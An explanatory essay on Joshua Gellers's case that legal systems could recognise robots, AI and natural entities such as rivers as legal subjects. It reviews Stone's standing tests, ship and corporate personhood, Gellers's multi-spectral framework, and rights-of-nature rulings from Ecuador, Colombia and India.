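# Joshua Gellers on Earth system law and the legal status of nature, robots and AI

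## Gellers, Earth system law and the idea of a nonhuman legal subject

Joshua Gellers is a political scientist at the University of North Florida who writes about environmental law, human rights and technology. He argues that legal systems can and should recognize nonhuman entities as subjects with claims of their own, including robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems as well as rivers and forests. He makes this argument in a book and an article. Routledge published the book, Gellers's *Rights for Robots* (2021), in October 2020, despite the later date on its imprint. The article, Gellers's *Earth system law and the legal status of non-humans in the Anthropocene* (2020), appeared online that year and then in the March 2021 volume of the journal *Earth System Governance*.

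Gellers studied environmental rights before he turned to robots. According to his University of North Florida profile, he earned a master's degree in climate and society in 2007 and a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Irvine, in 2014. His 2017 book, *The Global Emergence of Constitutional Environmental Rights*, is about rights that national constitutions give people, such as the right to a healthy environment. In later work he asks whether the environment, and then machines, can hold rights. In the acknowledgements to *Rights for Robots*, he thanks several environmental scholars and a panel at a 2019 conference in Mexico for helping him look at robots "through an ecological lens", and describes himself as an outsider among AI specialists. He also interviewed six robotics experts in Tokyo in August 2019, and two more replied by email, but he is wary of drawing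 firm conclusions from so few.

Two trends led Gellers to consider nature and robots together. Engineers were making robots that look and act more like people, and legislatures and courts were recognising rights in nonhuman entities. The turning point for the second trend was Ecuador's 2008 constitution, which has a whole chapter on the rights of nature. These are legal rights that nature as a whole, or a natural entity such as a river, holds in its own right. Gellers noticed that scholars of the rights of nature wrote almost nothing about human-made things, and that the few writers on robots who mentioned the rights of nature did so briefly.

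Gellers opens the article by asking, "Who belongs to communities of justice in the Anthropocene?" A community of justice consists of those to whom justice is due, and the Anthropocene is the proposed name for the present age, in which human activity alters the whole planet. He begins with Earth system law, a proposed approach in which law must govern the whole interacting planet, including people. He then surveys the rights of nature movement and compares court cases from Ecuador, Colombia and India. He concludes that theory and practice both support a wider class of legal subjects, including natural and "artefactual" nonhumans (his word for made things considered as possible legal subjects), and that justice under Earth system law requires this widening. He was still working on the question in 2025, when he argued in *The matter with subjects of justice* that every theory of justice for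 nonhumans must explain convincingly who its subjects are.

### Persons, subjects and moral status

Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as a human being, a company or, in some countries, a river. A legal subject is an entity whose own claims the law can recognise, whereas a legal object is something people own or regulate. The ideas of legal person and legal subject overlap heavily, and many lawyers use the terms interchangeably, but "subject" emphasises whose interests a court considers. A legal right is one particular claim, and different legal persons hold different sets of rights; a company, for example, can own land but cannot vote. In ethics, a being has moral status if its treatment matters for its own sake, whatever the law says.

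A company has legal personality without moral status. It can make contracts and sue, yet hardly anyone thinks that winding it up wrongs the company itself, as distinct from its staff and shareholders. In the United States, companies owe their legal position partly to accident. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, an 1886 tax case, the Supreme Court found for the railroad on a technical point of California law, without considering whether a company could think or suffer. Gellers recounts that the court's reporter then added to the published report words from a private memo in which the chief justice wrote that all the justices took the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to cover corporations. Scholars still dispute whether those words count as precedent.

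Ships became legal persons because a ship's owner may live in another country, out of the court's reach, while the ship lies in the harbour, where officials can seize it. Admiralty courts therefore let an injured party sue the ship itself. In the 1844 case of the brig *Malek Adhel*, the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship used for piracy without its owners' knowledge, and Justice Joseph Story described the case as one brought "against the vessel for an offense committed by the vessel". Gellers holds that the judges acted out of practical convenience and had no theory about what a ship is, although sailors gave ships names and called them "she".

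Enslaved people had full moral status, but American courts classed them as property. Legal personality and moral status can therefore each exist without the other, although Gellers notes that some writers still regard moral personhood as a precondition for legal personality.

Gellers reviews four theories of why companies are legal persons, which differ in how much they support personhood for a river or a robot. The association theory holds that a company stands in for its members and derives its status from theirs, so nothing follows for an entity without members. The grant theory holds that the state creates companies for the public good, so it could presumably create other persons too. The unique entity theory treats the company as distinct from both its members and the state, and the reality theory treats it as a social fact that exists before the law acknowledges it. Gellers thinks the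 ship comes closest to the unique entity theory. That makes the ship a more useful precedent for him than the company, since a ship has no members. It is also a rather bleak precedent, because the *Malek Adhel* acquired only enough legal personality for the government to confiscate it.

### Stone's tests and the Mineral King case

The proposal to give nature legal personality for its own benefit goes back to the USC law professor Christopher Stone. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (1972) proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers, and for "the natural environment as a whole". People could still fell trees under his proposal, because rights can have limits. He observed that people have rights but states still execute some of them, and that corporations have rights but cannot plead the Fifth Amendment.

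Stone began with the history of rights, in which every extension to a new kind of holder had seemed unthinkable beforehand. A Virginia court in 1858 struck down a will that let slaves choose between freedom and sale, because in law a slave was "not a person, but a thing". A Wisconsin court in 1875 told a woman that nature had not made her sex for the practice of law. Early judges found the corporation just as strange. This history is good evidence that a proposal can sound absurd and be right. It is less useful for telling which odd proposals are right, because the reasons for extending rights differed. The law had wronged slaves and women by excluding them, whereas corporations gained legal personality because people found it useful.

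Stone's more lasting contribution was his definition of a holder of legal rights. He argued that a legal right exists only if some public body is prepared to review conduct that conflicts with it. For an entity to hold rights of its own, three more conditions must be met. Legal proceedings can be started at its behest, the court considers injury to the entity itself when deciding on relief, and the relief benefits the entity. He illustrated the difference with two slave-owning societies whose laws both discourage beatings. In the first, a master can sue a man who beats his slave and collect the fall in the slave's market value. Only in the second does the slave hold rights, because the slave can sue and recover for pain and suffering.

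At common law, a polluted stream was in the same position as a slave whose master sues. Only a downstream landowner could sue, and a hundred owners who each lost $100 a year might all decide that a lawsuit wasn't worth the trouble. If one did sue, the judge weighed the polluter's costs against the neighbours' costs and ignored the harm to fish and turtles. Any damages went to the landowners. Stone imagined a polluter who does $10,000 of harm a year to the stream but only $3,000 to the owners who sue. If stopping would cost more than $3,000, the polluter pays the owners and keeps polluting.

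Stone answered the objection that streams cannot speak by saying that companies, infants and universities cannot either, and that lawyers speak for them. He suggested that a friend of a threatened natural object should be able to ask a court to appoint a guardian for it, as relatives do for a person who can no longer manage their own affairs.

Stone's tests for holding a legal right do not depend on consciousness. He limited his article to natural objects, but in a footnote, nearly fifty years before *Rights for Robots*, he invited readers to consider where the analysis would also apply to animals and to "humanoids, computers, and so forth". The tests define what it is to hold a right but leave open who ought to hold one. They make the most practical difference where harm to the entity exceeds the loss to its human neighbours, as with the stream. If a robot's injury amounts to a repair bill,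 its owner can already sue for the same sum, so an advocate of robot rights needs to explain what else is bad for the robot.

Stone's idea reached the US Supreme Court in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the year he published it. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, sought to stop federal officials from approving a $35 million Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sequoia National Forest. It chose not to plead that its own members used the valley, and relied on its long record of concern for such places. The justices held by four votes to three that this did not give it standing, the entitlement to bring a case, because a party must itself be among the injured.

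Justice William O. Douglas dissented and would have let the suit proceed in the valley's own name, as *Mineral King v. Morton*. He cited Stone and pointed out that a ship already has a legal personality and that an ordinary corporation counts as a person in court. He argued that people with a "meaningful relation" to a river, whether they fish it, canoe on it, study its animals or cut timber beside it, should be able to speak for the values it represents.

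A dissent binds no court, but the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, which tracks such legal developments, calls this one a cornerstone of the rights of nature movement. The majority had left the club free to amend its complaint. High Country News reports that the club did so, pleading harm to its members, and that the plan for the resort at Mineral King ended. This outcome is more awkward for the movement, because ordinary human standing had been sufficient. That standing depended on people hiking and camping in the valley, however, and a place that nobody visits would have had no such plaintiff.

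### Earth system law

Earth system law starts from the planet, whereas Stone and Douglas argued from particular places. Kotzé and Kim (2019) introduced the idea in *Earth system law* because environmental lawyers and researchers on Earth system governance had taken too little notice of each other. Earth system governance is the study of the formal and informal rules by which societies steer their effects on the planet. In *Exploring the Analytical, Normative and Transformative Dimensions of Earth System Law*, Kotzé and Kim (2020) argued that international environmental law could not go on in its present form. The Earth System Governance Project, a research network of which Gellers was a fellow, set up a Task Force on Earth System Law to develop the idea.

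The complaint against existing law has five parts, which du Toit and Kotzé (2022), in *Reimagining international environmental law for the Anthropocene*, illustrate from recent treaties and negotiations:

- **Low ambition.** At the Glasgow climate conference of 2021, states called for a "phase down" of coal power after a last-minute retreat from "phase out".
- **Control by states.** Governments make and enforce the rules, and at Glasgow the people whom climate change hits hardest had very little access to the rooms where governments decided.
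- **Human-centredness.** Even a 2021 draft that would make "ecocide" an international crime defines wanton damage partly by comparison with the expected social and economic benefits.
- **An assumption of stability.** The rules presuppose the steady conditions of the Holocene, the epoch that began at the end of the last ice age.
- **Piecemeal treatment.** More than 1,300 separate environmental agreements exist, and a remedy under one can cause damage that falls under another.

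Kotzé, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Earth system law*, give biofuels as an example of the last fault. Replacing petrol with biofuels may cut greenhouse gases but worsen water scarcity and nutrient pollution.

To address these complaints, Du Toit and Kotzé want stricter goals, like those of the ozone treaty, which aims to eliminate the substances that damage the ozone layer. They want authority spread over many bodies, from cities upwards, and rules that officials can adjust as the planet changes. They also want law to address the Earth system as a whole and to care for nonhuman beings for their own sake. For this they cite the nonbinding World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982 and which calls for respect for every form of life regardless of its worth to humans.

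Gellers is one of the nine authors of the paper by Kotzé and colleagues, published online in December 2021 and in the journal's 2022 volume. They describe Earth system law as a way of thinking about what law is for and how to design it. They say it is not yet a body of law, although it could become one, so a litigant could not win a case by citing it. Some of its contributors also find it vague. Marie Petersmann, another of the nine, objected in *Sympoietic thinking and Earth system law* that its underlying systems approach remained elusive.

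The scope of Earth system law nonetheless leaves room for new legal subjects. If law has to govern a single system in which people, animals, rivers and the climate affect one another, a list of legal subjects drawn up for human society leaves out much of that system. Kotzé and colleagues want the list to cover human and nonhuman, living and non-living entities, because all of them are vulnerable when the system deteriorates. They quote Gellers's question about communities of justice as one that lawyers must face, and suggest weighing the interests of endangered bees alongside, or even above, those of beekeepers and honey consumers. This reasoning allows for nonhuman legal subjects but does not require them, since a fishing treaty can protect fish stocks and take full account of how the ocean works without giving the fish any claims.

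In Du Toit and Kotzé's account of Gellers's article, he argues that laws on the rights of nature counter injustices between generations and between species, and that the rights of nonhumans become active only when humans decide to enforce them. Nonhuman legal subjects therefore still need a human guardian of the kind Stone proposed.

Gellers himself extended the idea to machines. The joint paper's "non-living" entities are most naturally read as rivers, soils and the air, and the paper mentions robots only as a possible means of informing the public about decisions. A robot is part of the Earth system because people build it from mined materials and run it on electricity, but the same is true of a motorway. Gellers needs a criterion for recognising robots but not motorways as legal subjects, and Earth system law does not supply one.

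## The argument for robots and AI as possible legal subjects

In the last two chapters of *Rights for Robots*, Gellers tries to show that a robot could be a legal subject, and how a court might pick out the robots that qualify. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human activity has changed the planet so thoroughly that no real line divides the natural environment from the built one.
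2. Robots and other artefacts therefore belong to the environment, as rivers and forests do.
3. Legal systems already make persons of nonhuman entities, including ships, companies and rivers, for practical reasons and without asking whether they have minds.
4. So no principle keeps artefacts out, and a robot can be a legal subject.

This is a weak conclusion, about what the law may do. Gellers also wants a strong one, that justice requires the law to admit some artefacts, and for that he needs a further premise:

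5. Everything present in the environment is vulnerable, and a just legal order must be open to whatever is vulnerable.

Gellers drew much the same distinction in an online discussion of the book. He wrote that robots could easily have legal rights, because some US laws already give delivery robots the rights of pedestrians. He treated whether they should have rights as a separate question and also answered yes. Delivery robots are a poor example by Stone's tests, because if a van hits one, the company that owns it sues and keeps the damages.

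### Malls, assemblages and active matter

Gellers relies heavily on the environmental philosopher Steven Vogel for the claim that nature and the built world have merged. The title of Vogel's 2015 book, *Thinking Like a Mall*, plays on the conservationist Aldo Leopold's phrase "thinking like a mountain". Vogel holds that the environment people live in is "always already a built environment". He rejects the usual view that artefacts differ from natural things because somebody intended them, since artefacts also have effects nobody intended. He would replace the word "nature" with "reality".

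This argument doesn't support everything Gellers concludes from it. People have influenced almost every forest, but forests, unlike robots, still grow without a designer. Gellers mentions a milder view, that things are artefacts to different degrees, depending on their materials and how much human effort went into them. He prefers Vogel's position, but even if no sharp line separates artefacts from natural things, a robot can still be much more of an artefact than a forest is.

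Gellers takes the idea of vulnerability from critical environmental law, a school that rejects the traditional foundations of environmental law. He draws mainly on Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos, who describes humans, natural things and technology as forming "assemblages", groupings that change with the situation. On this view, environmental law has no fixed definition of the environment. Gellers compares it to an amoeba, which expands and contracts to take things in or leave them out. This "open ecology" has no centre, and its members share an exposure to harm. "As soon as one is present, one is vulnerable," Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos writes. Vulnerability in this sense does not require consciousness, so a robot has it too.

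New Materialism is a philosophical movement that regards matter as active rather than inert. As Gellers reads it, there is no meaningful distinction between organic and inorganic matter, and both have agency, a power to act and produce effects. He uses this to argue against the tradition that reserves moral rights for beings with reason and will. If all matter has agency, nobody can exclude a robot for lacking it, but agency doesn't count in the robot's favour either, because all other matter, including gravel, has it too.

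Gellers finds a more selective argument in ecocentrism, the view that whole ecosystems have value of their own. Arne Naess, the philosopher behind the ecocentric movement of deep ecology, held that all living things have a right to live, and he counted rivers and landscapes as living in a broad sense. Where these rights conflict, Naess would ask how vital the interest is and how near the being is to us, including how near we feel to it. Gellers points out that people could apply these measures to a machine, which might qualify for a right to live if it matters to a culture, could stop working, and is lifelike enough for people to become attached to it.

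### What each conclusion needs

The weak conclusion needs only the premise that law creates persons for practical reasons. The law already treats ships and companies as persons, and both are human creations, so a robot could become a legal person without anyone dissolving the line between nature and artefact. Gellers comes close to conceding this when he discusses Indian rulings in which judges said that any object could become a legal person if society needed it, and remarks that redefining nature might then be unnecessary in practice. The weak conclusion is therefore secure, but it gives legislatures no reason to make robots legal persons.

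The strong conclusion depends on everything else on the list, especially the premise about vulnerability, which has the least support. A window is vulnerable because someone can break it, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes it anything. To supply the missing support, Gellers proposes what he calls a critical environmental ethic. It treats beings as parts of assemblages rather than as separate individuals. It puts the whole environment first but gives humans a special duty to protect it, since only humans can take on such a duty. It also gives Indigenous and other non-Western worldviews equal standing with Western ones, and requires attention to inequality and power. Its central rule, adapted from one of Leopold's, is that a thing is right when it tends to bring inclusion, compassion and resilience to all who are present in the open ecology.

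The ethic assumes that "all" includes robots, so it offers no argument to someone who doubts that a machine can be owed compassion. Gellers says only that the ethic "could support" extending rights to any entity.

Gellers's argument is stronger where a community already regards machines as kin. He cites Indigenous writers who extend the circle of relationships to robot dogs and AI, and the Shinto belief that objects as well as natural beings have spirits. In such a community, a court would have a reason to treat a robot as more than equipment. Gellers acknowledges that the borders of legal systems rarely match those of cultures, so a judge would have to decide whose idea of kinship applies.

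### Why Gellers rejects single tests

The usual properties approach bases an entity's status on one trait. The best-known such trait is sentience, the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure, which the philosopher Peter Singer made central to animal ethics. Gellers finds sentience less clear and less useful than it looks. Some writers hold that a plant has an interest in staying alive even though it feels nothing. The animal rights lawyer Steven Wise argues that common law judges will accept autonomy, but not sentience, as sufficient for legal personhood.

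Consciousness is harder still, because theorists disagree about whether it lies in the brain, in the interaction between an agent and the world, or in all matter, and nobody can inspect another mind directly. Yoshikazu Kanamiya, an expert Gellers interviewed, told him that without a model of consciousness it is difficult to say whether a robot has any. Intentionality, the directedness of a mind towards things, comes in too many degrees. Gellers's examples range from a potted plant growing towards a window to a computer opponent in a video game to a student studying for an exam.

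A demanding test also excludes some human beings, such as infants. Defenders of the test often include them anyway by appealing to human dignity, but Gellers objects that this reasoning is circular.

Gellers is equally critical of tests based on relations. Judges who respond to societal need usually do so after the damage has occurred, and critics can say that unelected officials are remaking the law. Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in other things, varies from person to person and favours whatever looks like us.

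In the online discussion, Gellers called the search for one decisive property "Sisyphean". Yet philosophers can disagree for centuries about a question that has an answer, and consciousness is no easier to detect when it is one criterion among several. Gellers avoids this difficulty by relying on what the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls "properties-as-they-appear-to-us". An observer can report how a robot seems without solving the problem of other minds. But a manufacturer could then raise a robot's standing by making its cries of pain more convincing.

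### The multi-spectral framework

In place of a single test, Gellers offers what he calls a multi-spectral framework, with four kinds of personhood and six criteria.

| Kind of personhood | Criteria | What a judge would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience |
| Moral | Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will |
| Relational | Contextuality | Ties to other beings, to society and to the ecosystem |
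| Relational | Physicality | What the entity consists of and how it appears to others |
| Legal | Capacity | Ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements |
| Legal | Utility | Practical reasons for treating it as a person |

To apply Gellers's framework, one first decides whether the question is moral or legal. For a moral question, one considers how the entity's properties appear to those who deal with it, how much each property matters in the setting, and the relations between the parties. Relational personhood comes first and affects how likely the entity is to qualify for moral personhood. For a legal question, one mainly considers capacity and utility, again in light of relations and surroundings. Gellers likens this method to that of an Indian court that combined statutes, religious doctrine, social need and the properties of animals.

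No criterion is necessary, and even a high score on one is not enough by itself. Gellers describes the framework and the ethic as "menus, not quadratic equations". He is not quite consistent, because he also writes that a robot with "sufficient capacity and/or utility" may qualify for legal personhood. "Sufficient" implies a threshold, although he gives none. "And/or" means that usefulness alone could be enough, which is the practical reasoning behind legal personhood for ships and companies.

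### Fi-Do and the stolen charger

Gellers gives the example of an elderly woman who lives alone and buys a robot dog, which she names Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts but hears well. She talks to the robot all day, and it cheers her up when it barks back or settles beside her on the couch. While she is out, a burglar steals its charging station, and Fi-Do runs out of power and stops moving. Gellers asks whether the robot has rights and whether the burglar violated them.

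Contextuality is high because the woman has named the robot and feels close to it, and because Fi-Do depends on other people for its power. Gellers adds that her society might give dogs and technology a special spiritual value. Mentality depends on how the robot seems to her. She can hear it yelp when it runs into a wall, but she would have to see its intentions, so she has a better sense of its simulated sentience. On utility, a claim in Fi-Do's name might deter burglars from robbing old people of their companions, or encourage people to treat robots and live animals more humanely. Gellers says little about capacity and gives no verdict, leaving legislators or judges to set out any rights.

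Suppose two judges agree on these facts. One gives most weight to contextuality and utility, and finds that Fi-Do is a legal person and that the burglar wronged it. The other gives most weight to autonomy and capacity, finds almost nothing under either, and holds that the burglar stole from the woman and wronged nobody else. Neither judge has misapplied the framework. Courts also weigh factors without a formula in other cases, such as deciding where a child should live after a divorce, but there they know that the factors serve the child's welfare. The judges in Fi-Do's case disagree about whether there is anyone whose welfare they should serve.

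The benefits that Gellers lists under utility go mostly to people and live animals. A legislature could secure them with a heavier sentence for stealing a companion robot from an old person, without making the robot a legal person.

In his other example, the owner of a humanoid sex robot named Pat strikes it across the face on the subway, horrifying the other passengers. Gellers considers the injustice of the blow when assessing Pat's personhood. This raises a further problem, because whether the blow wrongs Pat, rather than just upsetting the passengers, depends on what kind of thing Pat is.

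### Does the scheme let in everything?

Luciano Floridi's information ethics treats every entity as a form of information and gives each one some moral standing. In a note, Gellers criticises this view as "ontologically over-inclusive". He says it produces conflicts of interest that offend intuition and overlooks the meaningful relations between recognisable beings.

The complaint also applies to Gellers's own ethic. If whatever is present is vulnerable, and whatever is vulnerable falls within the ethical domain, then toasters and landfill sites fall within it too. Both ethics exclude little, though Floridi's covers information and Gellers's covers bodies and their groupings.

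Gellers's answer is that the ethic only makes an entity eligible, and the framework determines what it gets. Nobody names a toaster or grieves for it, and letting it sue would serve no public purpose, so it scores low on every line of the table. This is a fair reply for ordinary appliances. But Floridi could make a similar reply by giving most information very little weight. The framework also has no threshold, so it can't exclude the toaster, only rank it below Fi-Do.

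Including too many entities can also do harm. Kaczmarek (2026), in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*, disputes the common assumption that this is the cautious choice, and argues that in the short term the risks of over-attributing moral status to AI are more likely than those of under-attributing it.

### From the book to the xenobot

In 2024 Gellers returned to the ecological side of his argument in a dispute with Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente. In *Not Relational Enough*, Puzio (2024) argued that robot ethics treats relations with nonhumans too shallowly. In her view, people are entangled with other beings in how they perceive and act, so concepts such as autonomy and responsibility must include those ties from the start. In *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers (2024) objected that she had revised single concepts instead of starting from a whole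 ethical system, and that she had misrepresented earlier relational work. He also thought that machines enter the moral universe through their location in the larger environment and their importance to it, and that she had neglected this route.

The book lacks a criterion for deciding which machines can be legal subjects. Being located in the environment excludes nothing. Importance to the environment could distinguish between machines, but it picks out the wrong ones, because a power station matters far more to the environment than a robot dog does.

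Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, agreed that robot ethics should be ecologically sound, but called the approach in Gellers's book "very vague" and could not see how to put it into practice. She also questioned the word "us" in Coeckelbergh's phrase, because Gellers had extended it to cover "whomever or whatever" is present, including nonhumans. She asked how that would work and doubted the value of trying to identify an animal's own perspective on properties.

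Gellers next looked for a machine that even a strict environmental ethicist would have to accept. *Consider the xenobot*, which he wrote with the philosopher Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj and published in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in January 2026, takes as its example a tiny construction of living frog cells. A computer evolves the designs, and researchers build the best ones from the stem cells of frog embryos. Xenobots can move through water, heal after damage and, in a later version, replicate themselves.

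The paper is about moral considerability, meaning deserving any practical respect at all, rather than legal personhood. In the conference draft, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj distinguish what could be morally considerable from what should be. To show that a machine could be, they set a deliberately severe standard, under which it must be an individual, be alive, and pursue biological goals such as self-preservation. Xenobots come close to meeting it. But the restated standard in the draft also requires the entity to be natural and to have come into existence without human intervention, and xenobots plainly don't meet that requirement.

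They therefore fall back on a much looser criterion from the environmental ethics of the 1980s, "being in existence". A xenobot is a concrete individual that people can damage, so it qualifies on the same terms as a stone. Once it qualifies, they argue, people must consider everything about it, including its powers of movement and self-repair. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from using its capacities without a good reason. They leave for later work how much this should weigh against the interests of humans and natural beings, so the question that divided Fi-Do's two judges stays open.

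To argue that machines deserve consideration, they appeal again to the Anthropocene, as well as to the philosophy of technology and non-Western thought. They find no agreement in their own survey of non-Western thought, so these views are a reason to hear the case for machines but do not decide it. Scholars of ubuntu, an African philosophy that ties personhood to relations with others, are split over robots. When a Plains Cree scholar included AI among kin, members of other Native tribes responded with views ranging from qualified support to vehement opposition.

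The draft paper differs from the book in one respect. In the book, deep ecology was a promising source of support for robots. In the draft, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj call it "a rather difficult ally" because it values inanimate things for having originated independently of human beings. This removes one of the book's more selective arguments and leaves mere existence as the basis for including robots.

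The example also has little bearing on ordinary machines. Bioethics Today's *Living robots* points out that xenobots are made entirely of cells and are not robots or machines in any traditional sense. Unlike xenobots, Fi-Do and chatbots do not heal or reproduce.

### AI without a body

Gellers means his argument to cover AI in general. In *Dangerous gatekeeping*, a 2026 essay whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he mocks rankings of moral worth that leave artificial agents "politely waiting their turn". Yet much of what he has written about vulnerability and physicality presupposes a body, and his co-author, Hoły-Łuczaj, has explicitly excluded AI that lacks one. In their draft, they report her 2019 argument that digital artefacts are not morally considerable, because nobody can compromise their physical integrity. They do not reject it, although they defend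 the moral considerability of "intelligent machines".

Under the multi-spectral framework, a language model can score zero on physicality and still score well on contextuality if someone confides in it every day. Its lack of a body may put it at some disadvantage, because people in an experiment Gellers cites showed more empathy towards a physically present robot than towards a disembodied one. The weak conclusion easily covers language models, since companies have no bodies either and a legislature with a practical reason could make software a legal person.

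The strong conclusion doesn't fit an AI model well. A model runs on physical chips that someone can destroy, but the same model may be running in a thousand other places. If its operator deletes one copy, it is hard to say what has been harmed. Treating the model, the chips and the users as one assemblage would include a physical body, but a court would still have to decide which part of the assemblage was the claimant.

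## What the law on the rights of nature shows

Gellers compares four court rulings, one from Ecuador, one from Colombia and two from the Indian state of Uttarakhand, as evidence that legal systems already recognise new kinds of subject. None concerned a machine, so their value for his argument depends on whether the judges' reasons would also apply to an artefact.

### Ecuador and Colombia

The world's first successful lawsuit over the rights of nature concerned the widening of a road between Vilcabamba and Quinara in southern Ecuador. Contractors worked without an environmental impact assessment, planning permits or a plan for the debris, and rock ended up in the Vilcabamba River. The river narrowed and ran faster, and the resulting erosion and floods harmed people along its banks. Two complainants, Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, argued that the project violated the river's own rights.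 On 30 March 2011 the provincial court in Loja agreed, granted an injunction and held the provincial government liable for damages.

The judges in *Wheeler* relied on Article 71 of the 2008 constitution, which gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence and for the regeneration of its cycles. They called injuries to nature "generational injuries" because the effects reach people not yet born. They also quoted at length from a speech by Alberto Acosta, a former president of the assembly that wrote the constitution, who held that ecosystems have value whether or not they are useful to people. Gellers reads the decision as giving rights to whole ecosystems rather than to individual natural things, and he sees little room in it for anything that isn't natural.

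The Colombian case began when Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities on the Atrato River, in the Chocó district, asked the state to stop illegal mining and logging, which were putting harmful chemicals into their water. Government bodies rejected the allegation of illegal mining and, partly for that reason, first turned the communities away. The Constitutional Court disagreed in November 2016. Its judges compared three ways of valuing nature and chose ecocentrism, under which nature is "a subject with its own rights". They tied this to what they called biocultural rights, the rights of ethnic communities to look after their territories and natural resources under their own laws and customs. Monishaa Suresh reports in a George Washington University blog post that the court's order also set up a commission of 14 river guardians.

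Gellers argues that because the court took Indigenous worldviews seriously, it left room for entities that matter to a culture "irrespective of their material composition", which could include machines. But the judges defined biocultural rights in terms of territory and natural resources, so a community that regarded a robot as kin would have to persuade them to extend those rights to something that is neither.

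### The Ganges, the Yamuna and the glaciers

The cases behind the Indian rulings began as ordinary complaints about bad administration. In 2014 Mohd Salim petitioned the High Court of Uttarakhand over illegal construction on government land by the Ganges. Ranjan's *Rivers in the Court* reports that neither his petition nor the later one about the glaciers asked for rights of nature, and that nobody raised the idea in court before December 2016. That month the judges ordered officials to evict two occupants, banned mining in the river bed and told the central government to set up a management board for the Ganges within three months.

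The occupants were still there in March 2017, and the states of Uttarakhand and Uttar Pradesh were not cooperating over the board. Judges Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh called this "a sign of non-governance". On 20 March they declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries legal persons with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person".

The judges reasoned that the rivers are sacred to Hindus and were in danger of disappearing, that they sustain the health of everyone who lives along them, and that the law can create new persons as society needs them. For the last point, the judges relied on decisions about religious property, which they quoted at length in the judgment, reproduced in Law Web's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017). Under Indian law, a consecrated Hindu idol can own property and pay tax through a human manager. In a 2000 case, the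 Supreme Court wrote that a juristic person, another term for a legal person, "may be any entity, living inanimate, objects or things".

The judges appointed three officials to act as the rivers' parents, including the state's chief secretary and its advocate general, who was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings. The advocate general was an odd choice of guardian, since the state's inaction had prompted the ruling and the advocate general is the state's own senior lawyer. Stone, who proposed guardians for natural objects, would probably not have chosen the defendant for that role.

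Ten days later the same two judges decided the Glaciers case. Lalit Miglani, an advocate, had petitioned in 2015 about untreated industrial waste in the Ganges, and after the river ruling he asked the court to treat the Himalayas, glaciers and streams the same way. The judges added forests, meadows, wetlands, waterfalls and the air. They held that polluting any of these is legally equivalent to harming a person, and that natural entities have a right to exist and regenerate. This time they appointed seven guardians, including the environmental lawyer M.C. Mehta.

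They also drew on climate science, foreign law and several international declarations, which they quoted at length. These authorities do not all support the same conclusion. The text in Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand* (2022) includes the World Charter for Nature but also the 1992 Rio Declaration, whose first principle puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development".

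The table gives the main points of Gellers's comparison.

| Ruling | Complaint | Basis of the reasoning | Possible legal subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheeler*, 2011 | One project harming nature and people | Domestic law, Indigenous ideas | Natural entities |
| Atrato River, 2016 | Mining and logging harming nature and people | Domestic and international law, Indigenous ideas | Natural entities |
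| Ganges and Yamuna, 2017 | General degradation harming nature and human values | Domestic law, religious beliefs | Nonhuman entities of any kind |
| Glaciers, 2017 | General degradation harming nature and human values | Domestic, foreign and international law, religious beliefs | Nonhuman entities of any kind |

### From a river to a machine

Gellers reports that none of the four courts redefined nature to include built things, so none adopted his premise that the natural and the artificial have merged. He relies instead on the last column of the table. He concludes that the Latin American rulings support personhood for natural entities, while the Indian ones "unequivocally support" recognising artefacts such as intelligent machines, provided society needs it. He calls this assessment tentative because four cases are too few to generalise from.

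"Unequivocally" is too strong. The Indian judges recognised only natural entities, and they mentioned "objects or things" only to explain why a river could qualify. A later court deciding a case about a robot could treat those words as background.

Gellers could have made a better case from the older decisions the judges quoted. Jolly and Menon (2021) point out in *Of Ebbs and Flows* that the 2000 case gave legal personality to the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh holy book. Books and carved idols are both artefacts, so Indian courts had recognised made things as legal persons, without any theory of the Anthropocene, long before anyone asked them to recognise a river.

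Still, an idol is not much like a robot. In a 1999 decision, which Law Web also reproduces, the Supreme Court distinguished natural sacred images from man-made ones. Worshippers discover a natural image, and it needs no ceremony. A man-made image becomes a person only after a consecration that, for believers, fills it with an eternal spirit. The judges added that the legal person is not the particular image but "a particular bent of mind" that consecrates it. The arrangement also provides an owner for property that worshippers have given to the deity.

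On this reasoning, a robot that a congregation had consecrated and endowed might have a decent claim to legal personhood, while Fi-Do, the robot dog whose owner loves it, would have a much weaker one. In either case the court would be serving what the 2000 judgment called "the needs and faith of the society", which are human needs. The Indian decisions are therefore good evidence that the law may make artefacts legal persons, but they do not support the further claim that justice to the artefact requires it.

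Gellers chose four celebrated decisions that all upheld rights, so his comparison can show how judges reason when they are willing to recognise a new subject, but not why others refuse. As he notes, people had also suffered harm in every case, and they brought the complaints. So no court in his sample had to decide whether it would act for a nonhuman when no human had been hurt.

### What became of the rulings

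The river ruling was in force for less than four months. Down To Earth reported that Uttarakhand appealed, arguing among other things that flood victims could sue the rivers' guardians. On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court suspended the ruling with one sentence: "In the meantime, the operation of the impugned order shall remain stayed." A stay stops a ruling from taking effect while an appeal is pending, but does not decide whether the ruling was right.

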